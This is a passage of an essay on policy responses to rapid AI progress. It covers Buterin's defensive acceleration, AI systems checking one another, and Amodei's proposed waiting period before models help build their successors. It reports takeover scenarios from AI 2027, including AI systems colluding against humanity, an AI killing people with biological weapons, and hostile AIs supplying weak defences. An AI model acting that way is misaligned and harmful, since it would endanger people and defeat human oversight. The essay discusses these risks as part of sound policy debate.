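Accepting machines as our successors doesn't justify haste either. Someone may hope that machine minds will fill the galaxy with science and art, but the machines that win might feel nothing and spend everything on copying themselves. Competition favours whatever spreads, whether or not it is worth having, and nobody could correct the mistake afterwards. In his 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom calculated that the future could be so long and so large that cutting the risk of losing it by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

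A person who will accept any successor, however empty, can stop worrying about mistakes but has no obvious reason to prefer a fast transition to a slow one.

### Let AI systems check one another

Under Verdon's balance of power, an accelerationist can keep all three beliefs, but AIs do much of the correcting. If one company's AI misbehaves, another's can expose it or defend against it without waiting for a committee to act. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman partly agree. They write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, but they also want limits on superintelligence.

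Whether a balance of power lasts depends on how AI grows, as Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, explained in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. If every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, their relative power stays the same, but faster growth than that widens a small lead. His worst case is a sudden leap, such as a discovery that multiplies computing power by 100, because whoever makes the discovery can use it to find the next improvements before anyone else.

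For example, suppose two AI systems have percentage growth rates that rise in proportion to their capability, and one starts 20% ahead. By the time the follower has doubled in capability, the leader is 50% ahead. By the time the follower has grown fivefold, the leader is six times as capable as the follower.

If the balance instead holds and everyone speeds up together, the problem is that political institutions move slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares them to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. Markets rely on slow institutions like these. A firm cheated by another company's AI still needs a court, and an insurer needs a record of past losses before it can set a price.

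Financial markets have already had a small version of this. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by about 600 points in five minutes and regained most of that within half an hour. Many automated trading programs were competing at the time, but their competition did not prevent the fall. An automatic five-second pause in the futures market helped to stop it. The pause had to be set up beforehand, because people could not have agreed on one in the time available. American regulators published their explanation of the fall nearly five months later.

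This is a better position for Verdon than relying on competition alone. People could write the rules in advance and let machines enforce them at machine speed. They would still have to foresee roughly what might go wrong, which is much easier with a falling share price than with a new kind of AI.

AI systems might also stop checking one another. In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese systems make a deal at humanity's expense. Even without a deal, companies train their models on similar data by similar methods, so a model may have the same fault as its rival and overlook it.

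### Speed up defence first

Buterin proposes d/acc, in which the "d" stands mainly for defence, though he also connects it with decentralisation and democracy. He introduced it in November 2023, a month after Andreessen's manifesto, for people who are enthusiastic about technology but not about all of it equally.

In *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024), Buterin rejects slowing or pausing AI and wants to speed up technologies that make societies harder to hurt. These include physical protection such as better fortifications, systems that can keep a society running under attack, such as the satellite network Starlink, and protection against disease, such as vaccine platforms that developers can quickly adapt to a new virus. He also wants better computer security and better ways of telling what is true.

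Such defences give people more time to correct mistakes without requiring anyone to stop. Clean indoor air slows the spread of a new virus whether it came from an animal, a terrorist or an AI. Governments can also start now, without first settling how fast AI will improve.

Buterin applied this reasoning to *AI 2027*, in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in the "race" ending. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) objects that the scenario gives extraordinary powers only to the AI. The scenario itself implies that people should expect cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029, as well as mind uploading, and Buterin argued that a world with such technology would also have far better defences against an engineered disease.

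This is a fair criticism of the scenario, but a defence still takes time to deploy after it has been invented. Suppose attackers need to build a weapon once, while defenders have to install air filters in 100,000 buildings. At 1,000 buildings a week, the installation would take nearly two years, however quickly an AI designed the filter. Buterin agreed that many of his countermeasures would be unrealistic to deploy on a short timeline in the present world, but argued that *AI 2027* describes a different one.

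If the most capable AI systems design the defences, and those systems are working together against people, they can supply poor ones. For d/acc to work against hostile AI, defenders need systems that are both good enough and independent of the attacker, so d/acc still depends on a balance among rivals.

Recent events at Anthropic show that AI can help defenders and that defence takes time. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This let it move staff to security, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) adds that Anthropic's own models did much of the finding. Buterin would expect AI to help in this way, but Anthropic also freed staff for the work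 by delaying its next model. A water company with the same kinds of weaknesses doesn't have Anthropic's best models or its engineers.

In a January 2025 follow-up to his original essay, Buterin went beyond defence and described a possible last resort, a "soft pause" that would cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Large AI machines would contain chips that needed fresh permission every week from several international bodies. In May 2026 he was still looking for protection that doesn't depend on a central authority. In *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, Buterin, Dew and Pande (2026) discuss "sanctuary technology", which provides safety and coordination without taking away people's freedom.

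### Slow down at a threshold

The remaining option is to go fast now and slow down when AI becomes dangerous. It suits Altman, who replaced his 2023 hope for a naturally slow takeoff with a call for agreed limits. It also appeals to many people who build AI. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "deliberately" pacing automated AI development, and said these tools did not yet exist. They did not call for an immediate slowdown.

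By September, Amodei wanted to slow AI development as well as build the means to slow it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but that its capabilities should advance more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. He thought progress would "still seem fast". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he values the benefits, and he believes companies can build AI safely.

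His November essay outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess the risks when they begin training a model or using it internally, and give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Government or licensed testers could block a release or a training run. Either could also be blocked if a company reached a capability threshold without matching progress on safety. The newest element is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to help build the next one.

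The wait would slow only the use of AI to build better AI. A company could still sell the model to a hospital or use it for safety research, so much of the benefit would arrive on time.

The rule limits how often AI can build on its own latest work. A chain in which each model helps build the next can have at most four links a year with a 90-day wait, or six with a 60-day wait. If each link doubles capability, capability can grow at most 16-fold a year in the first case and 64-fold in the second. A company might avoid the rule by making many small improvements, none of them "significantly more capable" than the last. The rule also doesn't limit how much capability can increase from one model to the next.

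Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a wait of only 14 days, which it describes as an experiment. That allows 26 links a year, or about a 67-million-fold increase in capability if each link doubles it. Training and testing currently take much longer than two weeks, so the wait adds only a modest delay. If AI could one day build a successor within hours, a 14-day wait would still permit an explosion.

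*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) is scathing about the number. Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing to 50. After reading the new essay, he revised the 50 to 85. If six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off, as he supposes, waiting 14 days before each one would add 84 days in all, and waiting 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. The longer wait could make a real difference if everyone observed it.

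Parekh reports that Amodei is cautious because only a few months usually separate the American laboratories, and their lead over China rarely exceeds six to twelve months. If a 90-day wait delayed each generation by the full 90 days, a company that waited alone could lose a six-month lead in two generations.

### Sacks's reply

Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leaders shape the rules to keep out competitors. He says the rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", particularly labs that sell a single family of models, and could not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

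Testing, audits and resident evaluators cost a small company roughly as much as a large one, so the objection has some force for a newcomer approaching the frontier. It has much less force for small custom models, since Amodei's framework would exempt companies that are far behind. It hardly applies to the waiting period, which imposes delay more than expense and falls hardest on whichever company has just moved ahead. A follower whose model does not advance the frontier could keep working and catch up, which is the opposite of what a leader trying to protect its position would want.

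In September, Sacks said that the laboratories were free to slow down voluntarily and that product liability should discipline them, rather than a system of government approvals (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He also told CBS News that the fears about AI were "becoming a panic".

Voluntary restraint is difficult because, as the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* explained, every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Anthropic's conduct gives some support to both sides. It delayed a model although no law required it to, but it adopted a period of 14 days, while its chief executive recommends 60 to 90. Liability has a different weakness, because it makes companies pay after they cause harm and so does little about a harm that leaves no working court or solvent defendant.

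### Who would notice the threshold?

Anyone who plans to slow down later needs someone to decide when. OpenAI wants companies to prove their safeguards before passing each capability threshold in a series. According to Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Downes dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh, but perplexity misses the effects of reinforcement learning, so a model could pass a dangerous threshold without any change in its score.

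Evaluation has been slow so far. METR published its view that Anthropic's models of 15 July might have crossed an early warning threshold 113 days after that date. A model finished on 15 July could have spent 99 of those days helping to build its successors under a 14-day rule, or 23 under a 90-day rule. METR was not working to such a deadline, and evaluators who already had access to the company's data would probably be quicker. But unless a law guaranteed that access, they would depend for it on a company that loses money whenever it announces that it must slow down.

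Amodei's waiting period partly avoids this problem because it would apply to every significantly more capable model, so nobody would have to recognise the dangerous one in time. But it would have to be in force beforehand, and VandeHei and Allen point out that there were no new laws eleven weeks after his first essay. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for his proposals outside Anthropic. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full recursive self-improvement could arrive before most institutions are ready for it.

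### What each answer gives up

Some of these answers work well together. Buterin combines faster defence with an emergency brake, and a waiting period would give defenders time to install what they have invented. Others are hard to combine. Someone who welcomes any machine successor has little use for defences that keep people in charge, and someone confident that transformation is decades away has little reason to want a waiting period this year.

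Evidence could count against Land's prediction about which minds will win, but it can't refute the wish for machine successors, because that wish is a judgement about what matters.

| Answer | Belief it weakens | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Expect a slower transformation | AI will transform the world soon | Productivity rises sharply in many industries within a few years of a new AI capability |
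| Accept machine successors | People can correct mistakes | Very capable AI systems keep trivial goals and still outcompete the others |
| Let AI systems check one another | People can correct mistakes, since machines do much of the work | The leader's advantage keeps widening, or rival systems cooperate against people |
| Speed up defence first | People should speed AI up, since only some of it qualifies | Attackers exploit new weaknesses faster than defenders can install protection |
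| Slow down at a threshold | People should speed AI up, but only until the threshold | Evaluators repeatedly identify a threshold after the models that crossed it have helped to build their successors |
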